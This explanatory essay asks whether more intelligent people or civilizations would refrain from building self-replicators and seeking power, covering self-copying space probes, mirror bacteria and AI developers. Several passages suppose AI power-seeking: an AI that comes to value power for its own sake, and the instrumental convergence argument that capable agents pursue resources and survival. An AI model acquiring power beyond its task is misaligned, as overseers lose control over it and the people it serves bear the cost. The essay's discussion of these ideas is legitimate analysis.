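# Whether Greater Intelligence Would Lead People to Avoid Risky Self-Replication and Power-Seeking, and How Far History Can Tell Us

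## The claim that more intelligent people would hold back

Some writers on technology and the long-term future argue that more intelligent people, or the members of a more intelligent civilization, would see the danger in making things that copy themselves or in seeking power over others, and would avoid both. Critics answer that greed, love and rivalry would persist however intelligent people became, or that a few exceptions would be enough to undo everyone else's caution. The dispute arises in largely unrelated debates about why astronomers have found no alien machines, whether scientists will refrain from making certain weapons and organisms, whether people should raise human intelligence by biological means, and how the developers of artificial intelligence (AI) will behave.

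In 1981 the physicist Frank Tipler argued in Physics Today that humanity is alone in the galaxy, because any other technical civilization would have sent out probes that build copies of themselves, and the probes would have arrived here by now. The physicist and novelist Gregory Benford replied in a 1982 letter to the magazine, *Extraterrestrial intelligence*, that releasing such machines might not be smart. They would change as they copied themselves, and might compete with their makers for raw materials or come home deranged. Benford thought a "wise society" would consider this long before it set out for the stars, and would keep any probes it launched close to home.

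A recent version of the claim, in tsvibt's blog post *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025), concerns AI. The post assumes that artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work) would kill everyone, a premise many researchers reject. It argues that most leaders of AI research do not want everyone to die, so they would not want to build such AI if they understood what they were building. Because smarter people find it easier to work out consequences, it concludes that smarter leaders would be more likely to stop.

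### Four steps that can fail separately

Both examples rest on the same chain of reasoning:

1. More intelligent people see the danger.
2. Seeing the danger changes what they want.
3. What they want changes what they do.
4. Enough of them act alike.

Intelligence does help people see some dangers. tsvibt gives the example of a pandemic, where someone who has played with exponential growth since the age of eight looks at the first thousand cases and the estimated rate of spread and knows at once to be afraid. But clever people are also good at talking themselves into things, and tsvibt concedes that even very smart people can bend their thinking to fit a falsehood. He answers that self-deception has limits. People easily dismiss something abstract and twenty years off, but hardly anyone steps off a roof sincerely believing they can fly. Knowledge also makes abstract things concrete, so a person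 who understands viruses recoils from a needle that has just been in an HIV patient's arm. This argument is convincing about viruses, where the science is settled, but less so about a machine that nobody has built, where able people still disagree about whether there is a danger.

To hold back, people must also care about the harm they foresee. A danger to themselves changes what they want almost automatically, because nearly everyone already wants to live, and tsvibt's example is persuasive largely because the disaster would kill the researchers too. But someone can clearly foresee harm to strangers, or to people a thousand years from now, and be indifferent. The philosopher Leonard Dung (2024) argues in *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?* that an artificial agent may likewise know what morality asks of it and still have no reason, from the standpoint of its present goal, to adopt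 a better one.

People also do things they would rather not do, and Thomas Hobbes gave the classic explanation in *Leviathan* (1651). Some people, he wrote, would be "glad to be at ease within modest bounds", but they have neighbors who enjoy conquest, and they would not last long if they only defended themselves. So they must expand as well. A physicist who would prefer that nobody build a certain weapon may build it for the same reason.

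How many people must hold back depends on how much harm one exception can do and whether anyone can stop it. Centauri Dreams' *Interstellar Probes Moving Beyond Bracewell* (2026) sets out the argument that if even one civilization had decided to send self-copying probes, they should have reached every star by now. When one exception is enough, a population can become much more cautious on average and still be in danger. Suppose a hundred laboratories could each make a dangerous self-copying organism, and each independently holds back with a probability of 0.99. The chance that all of them hold back is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. To raise that chance to 0.9, each laboratory would have to be about 99.9 percent reliable.

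Real laboratories are not independent, which may help. tsvibt expects that today's AI researchers would struggle to keep up their morale if a great many people who were obviously cleverer and better informed called their work too dangerous. He adds that societies usually rely on "strong moral majorities" to restrain the few who deviate, so unanimity may not be necessary. The AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio is less hopeful about the present. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, he points out that humanity is billions of minds rather than one, and that the separate interests of countries and companies are driving them into a race.

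### Intelligence, wisdom and restraint

Benford wrote of a "wise society", but a digest of the letters, Science Frontiers' *Don't build von neumann machines* (1982), asked whether an intelligent civilization would be "stupid enough" to build the probes. Intelligence is easily substituted for wisdom, but the difference matters a good deal to the claim that more intelligent people would hold back.

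According to *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026), one of the most widely accepted definitions of intelligence comes from the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who examined more than 70 others. Their paper *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007) defines it as an agent's ability "to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) points out in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* that if intelligence is simply success at getting what one wants, then Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. Such a definition would also decide the present question in advance, since everyone who seized power and kept it would count as intelligent for having done so. A narrower definition avoids this by treating intelligence as the ability to solve problems and find effective means to one's goals, whatever they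 are. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) describes it in much the same way in *The Superintelligent Will*, as "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning". In studies of people, intelligence is what cognitive tests measure.

Wisdom is good judgment about which goals to pursue and which risks to run, and the evidence so far suggests that it is only weakly linked to intelligence. *How to measure wisdom*, a psychological study, compared scores on four wisdom measures with scores on tests of reasoning and vocabulary. It found correlations between −0.15 and 0.22, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Even at the highest correlation, a reasoning test would account for only about 5 percent of the variation in wisdom scores. The link is hard to establish partly because psychologists do not agree on what they are measuring. *The Wisdom Researchers and the Elephant*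 explains that wisdom tests that stress thinking are more closely related to intelligence, while tests that stress other qualities are related to people's values and well-being.

Some evidence suggests that wise people care less about power. In *Wisdom and value orientations*, higher scores on two of the six wisdom measures were associated with valuing power less. Both were self-report questionnaires, however, so someone who likes to appear above ambition could produce the same pattern without being wise.

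Restraint means not doing something one is able to do, because it is risky or harmful. Holding back because one is unable to act, or to save resources, doesn't count. The astronomer Frank Drake, in another of the letters to *Physics Today*, thought civilizations wouldn't build self-copying probes because launching one fast enough to be useful would take as much energy as the United States produces in a century. If Drake was right, the energy required would explain a galaxy without probes, and their absence wouldn't be evidence of wisdom.

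### Why copying is a special risk

A self-replicator is anything that makes copies of itself that can also make copies. Bacteria are self-replicators, but a photocopier isn't because it doesn't make more photocopiers. Space probes and minds that run on computers could also be self-replicators.

Doubling sets self-replicating things apart. One copy becomes two, two become four, and after *n* doublings there are 2ⁿ copies. Ten doublings give 1,024 copies, and forty give about 1.1 trillion.

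In 1986, the engineer K. Eric Drexler imagined a molecular machine that needs 1,000 seconds to build a copy of itself. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) reprints the passage. If only the original machine built copies, there would be 36 copies after ten hours. Because each copy also builds copies, the number of machines doubles 36 times in those ten hours, to more than 68 billion. The trillionth machine appears after about eleven hours, and in less than a day the machines would together weigh a ton.

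Half of that trillion arrives in the final doubling. Someone who first notices the machines when they have reached 1 percent of their eventual number has fewer than seven doublings left, which at Drexler's rate is under two hours. The growth stops when the raw materials run out, and Drexler's machines live in a special chemical bath, so the danger depends largely on what a replicator can use as raw material. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, the computer scientist Bill Joy (2000) pointed out that a bomb goes off once, while one robot can become many. One lapse with a bomb therefore does limited damage, but one lapse with a self-replicator may be enough to cause a disaster.

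### Why people seek power they do not enjoy

Power-seeking means acquiring resources, influence or control over others. Some people want power for its own sake, but many more want it as a means to other goals, as people want money for what it buys.

Hobbes defined a man's power as his "present means to obtain some future apparent good". He saw in all mankind a restless desire for "power after power", but he did not attribute it to greed alone. He argued that a man who could be content with moderate power often seeks more because he cannot otherwise be sure of keeping what he has. So even if greater intelligence cured people of the love of power, they could still have understandable reasons to accumulate it. Power can also become an end in itself. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) describes how an AI that kept finding power useful might come to value it for its own sake, and remarks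 that many influential humans already do.

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. The thesis is about what is possible across all kinds of minds, and Bostrom regards human minds as a small, tight cluster among them. Even if it is true, more intelligent people could still tend to be more decent. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) rejects the thesis, arguing that intelligence and values are not absolutely separate.

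The instrumental convergence thesis is that agents with very different final goals would want the same means, such as survival and resources. Bostrom adds that a more intelligent agent is more likely to recognize those means. If so, intelligence encourages both caution and power-seeking, because the foresight that reveals a danger also reveals the uses of power. Philosophers also dispute this thesis. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in it but doubts how much it predicts. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that he would not rob a bank even though money is very useful to him.

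### Two counterclaims

One reply to the hopeful view is that people's basic motives would persist. Hobbes traced quarrels to competition, distrust and the wish for glory, none of which looks like a mistake that a better reasoner would stop making. Love is another such motive, since people take risks and gather wealth for their children. *Why would making humans smarter help?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by the AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, says that the smartest humans have the same basic prosocial motives as everyone else. That can sound reassuring, but if kindness carries over, ambition and jealousy presumably do too. The same page calls the fear of a power grab by enhanced people "entirely reasonable".

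The other reply is that people have expanded wherever they could, so their descendants will too. Eric Jones and Barham Smith of Los Alamos National Laboratory made this argument in their own letter to *Physics Today*. They wrote that human migrants will follow wherever probes go, and that "human history is quite clear on the point". Drake thought such confidence about aliens absurd. He answered that nobody has the data to theorize about alien societies, just as Aristotle lacked the data for a sound physics. The same doubt applies to human descendants who are far more capable than anyone alive.

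Optimists also use history. tsvibt cites a centuries-long trend toward longer lives, more liberty and less war as evidence that societies with more to spare aim more at the good. Anyone who rejects historical evidence to avoid the record of conquest must also give up this record of improvement.

### What each case can test

For self-replicating space probes, the claim depends almost entirely on the last of the four steps, because one exception could fill a galaxy and there is nobody to police it. Mirror bacteria, which scientists would have to build from mirror-image versions of life's ordinary molecules, are also self-replicators, but the relevant experts are few and can talk to one another, and a group of them decided against going ahead. The hydrogen bomb divided leading physicists who knew much the same science, so differences in intelligence poorly explain who opposed it and who built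 it.

Having children is the oldest form of self-replication, and many people now choose to have few or none. Falling birth rates matter here mainly because of the selection argument, which is that heritable dispositions to multiply become common over time, whatever most individuals prefer.

All of these cases involve imagined actors or unusual events. Research on intelligence, crime and cooperation covers large numbers of ordinary people, so it can show whether test scores and restraint go together at all. Because this research mostly covers the ordinary range of ability, it is also worth looking for greed, love and ambition in the lives of exceptionally able people.

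One plan based on this claim is human intelligence amplification (HIA), raising the intelligence of living or future people by biological or technical means. tsvibt favors it, but he followed his essay with *HIA and X-risk part 2*, a list of ways it might make matters worse. The AI researcher Beren Millidge is more hostile to it. In a passage quoted in *Positives of a future with human capability improvement over an AI future*, he objects that people merely assume enhanced humans would keep human values.

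AI developers are the closest thing to a current test of this claim. Thorstad lists OpenAI and Anthropic among the organizations that spend significant resources on studying and reducing existential risks from AI. Both companies also build some of the most capable AI systems in the world, and they can't be doing so because they are unaware of the warnings.

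## Self-replicating space probes and whether a wise civilization would build them

Astronomers have found no alien machines in the solar system, and one explanation is that every civilization able to build self-copying probes has had the sense not to. This is an extreme form of the claim that intelligence brings restraint, because it is true only if every such civilization in the galaxy has held back for billions of years.

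### Tipler's argument from the empty solar system

The astrophysicist Michael Hart made an early version of the argument in 1975, with ordinary starships. As Gizmodo's *Beyond Fermi's Paradox II* recounts, he estimated that a wave of ships moving at a tenth of the speed of light could cross the galaxy in 650,000 years, or in about two million if the crews stopped to found colonies. Since there are no aliens on Earth, Hart concluded that there are none in the galaxy.

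Tipler replaced the settlers with machines in a 1980 paper, which also appeared in Catalan as *Els éssers intel·ligents extraterrestres no existeixen* (1981). Assuming that human development is typical, he reasoned that a species able to signal between the stars would have rockets at least as good as ours. Within about a century it would also have a machine of roughly human intelligence that could build anything, including a copy of itself. Tipler called this a von Neumann machine, after the mathematician John von Neumann, who proved that one is possible in theory.

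The species launches a few of these machines at nearby stars. Each one finds asteroids or comets, uses them to build copies of itself and its rocket, and sends the copies to stars farther away. The species pays only for the initial launch. Tipler put the price of a slow probe at under $1 billion and thought that launching three would make failure very unlikely, so exploring the whole galaxy would cost about a tenth as much as the Apollo program.

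The time probes need to spread across the galaxy depends on their speed and on how long they take to copy themselves. Suppose the stars are 5 light-years apart and the probes travel at a twentieth of the speed of light. Each hop takes 100 years, and Tipler allowed another 100 for building copies. The probes therefore advance 5 light-years every 200 years and cross a galaxy 100,000 light-years wide in 4 million years. With the rockets of 1980, a single hop would take more than 10,000 years and the whole crossing about 300 million years, which is still under 3 percent of the galaxy's age.

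Tipler reasoned that nobody ever launched any probes, because none are here. To conclude that nobody else exists, he also had to show that anyone who could launch them would. He argued that nearly every motive for sending radio signals is also a motive for sending a probe, which can find even a species that has no radios. He also pointed out that all living things go through a phase of spreading into new environments. He inferred that at least some group within an intelligent species would try to spread to the stars, and that one machine would be enough. His later *Intelligent Life in Cosmology* (2007) is blunter and assumes that expansion, once begun, never stops. The point about living things is reasonable for creatures that evolved, although the astronomers Martin Rees and Mario Livio doubt that it applies to minds that natural selection did not shape.

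Probes may also be here unnoticed. *There Is No Fermi Paradox* (1985) calls the inference from "none seen" to "none exist" a sophism, and Tipler conceded that a sufficiently advanced visitor could hide, though he thought it more likely that old probes would have left the asteroid belt full of debris. In *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025), the engineer Ellery expects traces of asteroid mining to be hard to tell from natural processes, and suggests looking on the Moon for the isotopes that a nuclear reactor leaves behind. Hardly anyone has looked, so the solar system may well contain a few hidden probes, but we can be fairly sure that no swarm has ever consumed much of it.

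### Sagan and Newman's refusal

The astronomer Carl Sagan and his colleague William Newman worried about such a swarm and answered Tipler in 1983 in *The Solipsist Approach to Extraterrestrial Intelligence*. According to Wiley (2011), in *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth*, they argued that a wise and cautious civilization would never develop such machines because doing so would risk its own existence. A copying error might turn the probes against their home world, or it might remove the limit on their reproduction, and their descendants would then convert all the matter in the galaxy into more probes. Centauri Dreams' *Science Fiction and the Probe* summarizes the objection as the machines being too much like viruses to be worth building.

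The fear of a consumed galaxy sounds overblown, but the arithmetic of doubling supports it. A probe of a thousand tons would need only about 116 doublings to match the mass of all the stars in the galaxy. (The travel time between stars would make this far slower than the number suggests.)

Sagan and Newman appealed to the builders' self-interest, which makes their argument stronger than one that relies on kindness to strangers. But the probes travel away from their builders, so if something goes wrong after 50,000 years and 10,000 light-years, the victims will probably be somebody else, and the builders may no longer exist. A civilization that cared only about itself could therefore decide that the risk was acceptable.

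They did have other explanations, and the astronomer Kipping (2026) lists two in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*. One is that visitors deliberately bypassed the solar system because intelligence was evolving here. The other is that some civilizations built machines to hunt self-copying probes. According to Kipping, later work by Duncan Forgan found that these hunters would not reduce the number of probes by much.

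Tipler had seen the objection coming. His 1980 paper gives three reasons why a species need not fear losing control:

- The makers could weave the controlling program so tightly into the rest that a copy without it would not work at all.
- The probes could found colonies of their makers wherever they went, and the colonists could destroy any strays.
- The makers might not mind, because a von Neumann machine would be an intelligent being in its own right, made of metal and not of flesh.

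He defended the last of these with history. As civilization has grown, he wrote, racism has declined and more people have gained rights. If that continues, an advanced species would recognize its machines as its heirs and grant them their freedom. This argument is awkward for anyone who expects wisdom to produce restraint, because it has moral progress leading a species to free its probes. But it doesn't answer Sagan and Newman very well, since a species could believe that such machines have rights and still decline to build ones that are likely to be dangerous.

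### What the letter writers expected

The letters that Physics Today printed in March 1982 contain most of the positions people still hold. Benford expected cosmic rays to "sleet through" the machines and alter them, but his position was still milder than Sagan and Newman's. He wrote of keeping probes close to home, within a few hundred parsecs, or roughly a thousand light-years. He imagined thousands of these "spheres of self-interest" in the galaxy with little overlap, in which case we could live in a gap between them.

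Drake complained of "the readiness to assume the possible to be the inevitable". He thought a civilization with that much energy to spend would sooner build cities on its oceans and turn its polar regions into gardens. Michael Gerver of MIT said it was hard to get money even for projects that pay off in 10 or 20 years. He could easily believe that the chance of a species spending $30 billion on a payoff 10,000 years away was less than one in ten billion.

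Tipler replied that Drake's figure was for a probe that would arrive within a human lifetime or so, and that slower probes would cost between $3 billion and $30 billion. More recent estimates support Tipler. Ivliev (2026), in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, calculates that a 10-kilogram probe moving at a hundredth of the speed of light carries about 12.5 gigawatt-hours of kinetic energy, which a large power station produces in half a day. Cost therefore becomes a weaker explanation as civilizations get richer. Gerver's explanation still holds, but it depends on impatience rather than wisdom, and it might not apply to a species that lived for 10,000 years.

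Jones and Smith, who thought human history settled the matter, also disliked self-replicating probes. They asked what "self-respecting product of Darwinian evolution" would give the galaxy away to a swarm of probes, and how anyone could guarantee that the swarm would not turn on its makers. In their simulations, people travelled instead of probes, and their descendants filled the galaxy within 100 million years.

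History gives them some support. People have spread to nearly every place where they could live, in steps that the migrants, or at least their children, expected to benefit from. Benford observed in the same issue that there is no human precedent for research goals thousands of years away. The record therefore suggests that some people will go to other stars if they can ever live comfortably there, but it is little help in predicting whether anyone would pay for a probe whose first report would arrive about 10,000 years from now.

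### How likely is a runaway?

Wiley tried to estimate the danger that Sagan and Newman feared. To visit every star in the galaxy, the probes must copy themselves roughly 10¹¹ times, or about once per star. The cells of a human body divide about 10¹⁶ times over a lifetime, which is 100,000 times as many. If probes go wrong no more often per copy than cells do, the risk of a runaway during the entire mission is at most about 1/100,000 of one person's lifetime risk of cancer. Roughly two in five Americans get cancer at some point, which puts the risk of a runaway at no more than about four in a million.

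Wiley expects engineers to do much better than cells because, as Tipler argued, designers have foresight and evolution does not. A simple safeguard is a checksum, a short number calculated from the contents of a program. The machine repeats the calculation on each new copy and scraps the copy if the numbers differ. A 64-bit checksum misses a random error about once in 2⁶⁴ cases, or 18 billion billion. Even if all 10¹¹ copies contained a random error, the chance that any of them would slip through is around five in a billion. That seems to me a good answer to Benford's point about cosmic rays, at least as long as the part that does the checking is intact.

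The comparison with cancer, however, leaves out the most important danger, which is a flaw in the original design. A checksum only guarantees that the copy matches the original. If the makers gave the first probe a badly chosen goal, or a stopping rule with a loophole, the error checking would preserve that mistake in all 10¹¹ descendants and detect nothing, because nothing would have mutated. In software, design mistakes like these are much more common than flipped bits.

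Cancer also ends when the patient dies, and it almost never spreads to anyone else. A runaway line of probes has no host whose death would stop it, and by the selection argument, the copies that ignored their limits would come to outnumber those that obeyed them. A galaxy also has nothing like an immune system. The body's defenses can reach a bad cell in hours or days, but a warning from the far side of the galaxy could take 100,000 years to arrive.

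The figure of 10¹¹ covers a single mission in which every probe stops on schedule. In the same paper, Wiley estimates that if many societies have launched probes, between 100 and 10¹¹ should have reached each star. Multiplied by the number of stars, that makes 10¹³ to 10²² copies across the galaxy. The upper figure is a million times the number of cell divisions in a human life, and at the error rate of cells it would mean several hundred thousand runaways. Even if the risk looks negligible to each civilization, a runaway somewhere may be almost certain in a galaxy with many civilizations.

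Wiley argues that if we cannot imagine a group of "brilliant and wise humans" running amok as they explore the galaxy, we should not expect it of probes that are at least as clever. But this assumes that the probes' intelligence would make them wise, which is the claim in dispute.

Some writers have hoped that mutation would also limit the spread of probes. Three of the 1982 correspondents, all named Nadj, predicted that probes would sooner or later start to consume one another, since a finished machine is a richer source of parts than an asteroid. Wiley answers that the predators would rarely catch their prey, which are always moving outward at top speed, because the predators must also stop to copy themselves. *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes* (2022), which applies the standard equations for populations of predators and prey, also finds that predation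 among probes cannot explain why we have seen none. The chance of mutation may be a reason not to launch probes, but mutation would not have stopped them from spreading through the galaxy once someone had launched them.

### One exception is enough

Hart had already objected that an explanation based on aliens' choices must hold for every alien civilization. The astrophysicist and novelist David Brin later called this requirement the principle of non-exclusiveness. Kipping calls the failure to meet it the "monocultural fallacy", a term from Jason Wright and colleagues.

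If *N* civilizations each independently refrain from building self-replicating probes with probability *q*, all of them refrain with probability *q*ᴺ, by the same arithmetic as for the hundred laboratories.

| Number of civilizations | *q* = 0.99 | *q* = 0.999 | *q* = 0.9999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.999 |
| 1,000 | 0.00004 | 0.37 | 0.90 |
| 10,000 | about 10⁻⁴⁴ | 0.00005 | 0.37 |

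If 1,000 civilizations are each 99 percent likely to refrain from launching self-replicating probes, at least one will almost certainly launch them. With 10,000 civilizations, each must refrain with probability *q* of about 0.99993 for an even chance that none launches. For an even chance of universal restraint among *N* civilizations, the expected number that launch, *N* × (1 − *q*), has to be below about 0.7.

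The number of decisions about whether to launch probes may be much larger than the number of civilizations. At Tipler's prices, a company or a religious order could afford a launch, and a civilization that lasts for a million years has to keep deciding against it for all that time. A government could prevent some launches, but the restraint would then come from law enforcement rather than the wisdom of the average citizen.

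Kipping extends the problem to other galaxies. In his model, each galaxy has a small chance per billion years of starting an "infection", meaning anything that spreads outward and leaves the places it reaches without observers. The infected fraction of the universe is 1 − e^(−*kλ*), where *λ* is the rate at which infections start and *k* depends on how fast they travel and how long they have had to spread. For probes moving at a tenth of the speed of light, and starting 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang, half the universe is infected by now if about one galaxy in a million, or one star in 10¹⁷, has ever started an infection. If ten times as many galaxies had started one, 99.9 percent of the universe would be infected.

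These figures make restraint look like a very unlikely explanation for the absence of probes, but they do not prove that nobody has launched any. As Kipping points out, people could only have evolved in a place that probes had not reached, so we would find ourselves in an empty region even if most of the universe were full of them. *N*, the number of civilizations within reach, may also be tiny. If there have been only ten, a *q* of 0.99 leaves a 90 percent chance that nobody launched, and if there have been none, restraint isn't needed to explain the absence of probes. That absence is therefore at least as much evidence that civilizations are rare as that they are wise.

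### When the choices are linked

The formula *q*ᴺ assumes that each civilization's choice is independent of the others. A defender of Sagan and Newman can reply that the choices have a common cause. Every civilization able to build the probes must be intelligent, and if intelligence reveals the danger, they will tend to make the same choice.

A common cause of restraint can greatly change the probability that all civilizations refrain. Suppose there is a 99 percent chance that the intelligence needed to build probes always brings the sense not to build them, and a 1 percent chance that it never does. Any given civilization still refrains with probability 0.99, but now either all refrain or all launch, so the probability of universal restraint is also 0.99, whether there are ten civilizations or ten billion. More generally, if *s* is the chance that the common cause works on everyone, and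 each of *N* civilizations otherwise refrains independently with probability *q*, the probability that all refrain is *s* + (1 − *s*)*q*ᴺ, which is never less than *s*.

An explanation that applies to every civilization can be sound. The laws of physics, for example, prevent any civilization from building a perpetual-motion machine. But a common cause must be almost that strict to explain why no civilization builds self-replicating probes. If intelligence only raises *q*, each civilization's chance of restraint, from 0.99 to 0.999, the chance of at least one exception among a thousand civilizations is still nearly two in three.

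Intelligence might well lead everyone to the same facts about copying errors, but there is much less reason to think it would give them all the same goals. A small risk of a distant disaster will deter some people and not others. Ivliev makes this point against the astrophysicist Sergei Popov, who in May 2026 proposed his own common cause for civilizations not expanding. Popov expects advanced civilizations to hand their most complicated decisions to AI, which would see no sense in expanding for prestige or romance. Ivliev accepts that such an AI might reject expansion for those reasons. But what is rational depends on what one wants, and a civilization that wants to preserve its knowledge has a good reason to send copies of it elsewhere.

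Ellery also argues that probes are a rational strategy for both exploration and defense, since a civilization that knows nothing about its neighbors must worry about what they are planning. Anyone who thinks that more human lives make the world better has a motive too, because by one estimate Ellery cites, each second's delay in colonizing our supercluster of galaxies loses about 10¹⁴ potential lives. Neither fear of neighbors nor concern for future lives is obviously a failure of intelligence. If intelligence leads all civilizations to the same choice, that choice could just as well be to launch probes.

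*A Less Terrifying Universe* (2025) suggests that civilizations may stop exploring when the benefits no longer outweigh the costs and fears. After visiting the first few thousand small red stars, they are unlikely to learn much from another. This could apply to every civilization, even if none were wise. The explanation works better for ordinary probes than for self-copying ones, which would keep copying themselves after their makers lost interest.

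### Slow and limited copying

Much of the older debate assumed a choice between filling the galaxy and launching nothing. Ivliev agrees with Sagan and Newman that unlimited replication is dangerous, but concludes that replication should be controlled. In his example, a civilization selects the 10,000 or so star systems within 100 light-years and launches about one probe a year for 10,000 years. Each successful probe builds two or three more from local materials. After a few million years there are between a million and a billion probes, most of them dormant, and their makers keep the authority to shut each one down.

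Two or three offspring per probe is ordinary exponential growth, although Ivliev calls it "bounded growth, not infectious replication". Going from 10,000 probes to a billion takes only 17 doublings. The instruction to stop is what separates his machines from the ones Sagan and Newman feared. A shutdown order sent to a probe 5,000 light-years away would take 5,000 years to arrive, so the limits would have to be built into the probes.

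In *Prospect of von Neumann probes and the implications for the Sagan-Tipler debate*, Ellery proposes limiting how many generations of probes can reproduce, much as normal human cells stop dividing after about 50 divisions (the Hayflick limit). If each probe passed down a generation count and each hop covered 5 light-years, a limit of 50 generations would keep the probes within 250 light-years of home. That is a practical way to build one of Benford's neighborhoods, but it is much less useful for exploring the whole galaxy. Crossing the galaxy takes about 20,000 hops, so the limit would have to be about 20,000 generations. Since 37 doublings are enough to make a probe for every star, a limit that high would hardly restrict the number of probes.

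Ivliev also proposes that launching is rational if *pV* > *c*, where *p* is the chance, per billion years, of a catastrophe that would destroy a civilization confined to one place, *V* is the value the civilization puts on its survival, and *c* is the cost of sending backups. Since *c* is tiny for a rich civilization, almost any concern for survival is enough to justify launching.

The rule leaves out the possibility that the probes themselves cause a disaster. If such a disaster has probability *r* and does harm *D*, the condition becomes *pV* > *c* + *rD*. When launching takes almost no resources and the worst outcome is the loss of everything the civilization values, this reduces to *p* > *r*, which means the probes must be less likely to destroy their makers than the catastrophe they insure against. Two equally intelligent civilizations could estimate these probabilities differently.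 They could also disagree about whether *D* should include harm to strangers, which better estimates would not settle.

Ivliev suggests that the probes are missing because no old civilization near enough to reach us ever developed self-sustaining industry in space. He finds this simpler than restraint, which he does not think explains their absence. If he is right, the empty solar system is no evidence that intelligence leads to restraint, because no nearby civilization was able to build the probes.

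## Mirror bacteria and the scientists who decided against making them

The biologists able to work on a dangerous self-replicator on Earth would fit into one conference hall, so they can consult one another, which civilizations thousands of light-years apart can hardly do. In December 2024, 38 scientists, several of whom had been working toward creating mirror bacteria, warned in the journal *Science* that nobody should create them. This is probably the best example the optimists have of able people seeing a danger and stopping.

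### What mirror bacteria would be

Many molecules of life can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. Living things build their proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite form of every such molecule. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) explains that mirror life will not arise from existing life unless people make it, because evolution works in small steps and could not reverse all of an organism's molecules at once.

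Immune systems recognize bacteria largely by the shapes of their molecules. Two of the 38 scientists, writing in Think Global Health, compare recognizing mirror bacteria to putting a left hand into a right-handed glove. If the body's defenses cannot recognize mirror bacteria, an infection that would normally clear up could become fatal, and the same may be true for animals and plants. The viruses and amoebae that kill ordinary bacteria would have similar trouble, so mirror bacteria could spread like an invasive species and keep infecting new hosts.

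In *Confronting risks of mirror life*, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) warned that they could not rule out lethal infections across a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. They called their analysis "necessarily uncertain". They also considered whether biologists could make the bacteria dependent on something found only in a laboratory. Evolution or human error might defeat that safeguard, and once anyone had made a safe version, somebody else could remove it fairly easily.

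### How the builders changed their minds

According to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*, a group of scientists had already described the danger in *Science* in 1992, writing that mirror organisms "would have built-in immunity to attack from normal life". Research went ahead anyway. According to *Biological risk from the mirror world*, the geneticist George Church at first said in 2010 that mirror pathogens could not infect us.

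The synthetic biologists Kate Adamala and John Glass started work on a mirror cell in about 2018. They explain in *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn* that they hoped for a cleaner way to study living cells and for drugs that the body would not break down. Adamala also told The New York Times that the idea was "inherently incredibly cool" (Zimmer, 2024). In 2019 the US National Science Foundation gave Neal Devaraj and Farren Isaacs a grant for related work. UC San Diego's *Researchers ‘Handed’ $4M to Boot-Up Mirror Cell Synthesis* puts the grant at $4 million, while Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* puts it at $3 million. The project included an assessment of the risks of mirror life.

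Kevin Esvelt, an MIT biologist who studies the risks of biotechnology, had wondered vaguely about mirror cells for some time. As making them began to look possible, he took his concerns to biosecurity experts at the funder Open Philanthropy. In 2024 the Sloan Foundation's *Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund* grant supported scientist-led discussions about the threat. Immunologists, ecologists and plant scientists went through the risks with the people who had hoped to build mirror cells, and together they wrote a technical report of about 300 pages.

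Adamala, Glass, Devaraj, Isaacs and Church all signed the warning. So did Craig Venter, who led one of the first efforts to read the human genome, and the Nobel laureates Jack Szostak and Gregory Winter. Most of the signatories were at first skeptical that mirror bacteria could pose a major risk.

The change between 2018 and 2024 came about because someone pressed specialists in immunity and ecology to examine a question that synthetic biologists could not easily answer alone, not because any of these people became more intelligent. The 1992 warning had been available for 32 years in one of the world's most widely read scientific journals. Intelligence presumably helped the group follow the argument once they saw it, but it had not led them to look for it.

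The 38 scientists asked that nobody create mirror organisms, even ones with built-in safeguards, unless compelling evidence emerged that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. They wanted authorities not to permit research with that aim and funders not to pay for it, and they recommended controls on a few of the steps toward making such organisms. They proposed no new limits on ordinary research with mirror molecules, which cannot reproduce and may be useful as drugs.

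### What happened in 2025 and 2026

The first test of wider opinion came in February 2025, when nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers at the Asilomar conference center in California signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless future research convincingly showed that it posed no severe risks. It was one of 27 statements from the meeting. According to Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines*, a statement needed the support of only 10 percent of attendees, so the number of signatures is better evidence of agreement than the statement's acceptance.

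A conference on mirror life followed at the Institut Pasteur in Paris in June, with further meetings planned in Manchester and Singapore. *A New Social Compact to Grapple with “Mirror Life”* (Gillum, Daemmrich and Vogel, 2025) reports that by October, participants in a Washington workshop were discussing how to govern the field rather than whether to stop. In November the funder Renaissance Philanthropy announced that it would not support research toward mirror organisms. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace convened an international group to draft policy. Its *Mirror Life Policy Working Group* lists four co-chairs, two of whom, Wilmot James and Chenli Liu, had signed the original warning.

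Some scientists disagreed. Andrew Ellington of the University of Texas, quoted in Wikipedia's *Mirror-image life*, compared the proposal to "banning the transistor because you're worried about cybercrime 30 years later". Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, called the concerns "very theoretical" and thought bans premature. Ellington has a point about research whose uses nobody can foresee, but the transistor had enormous benefits that nothing else could provide. WHO sees few foreseeable benefits in mirror life beyond satisfying curiosity and technical ambition, since chemists can make mirror molecules without mirror bacteria.

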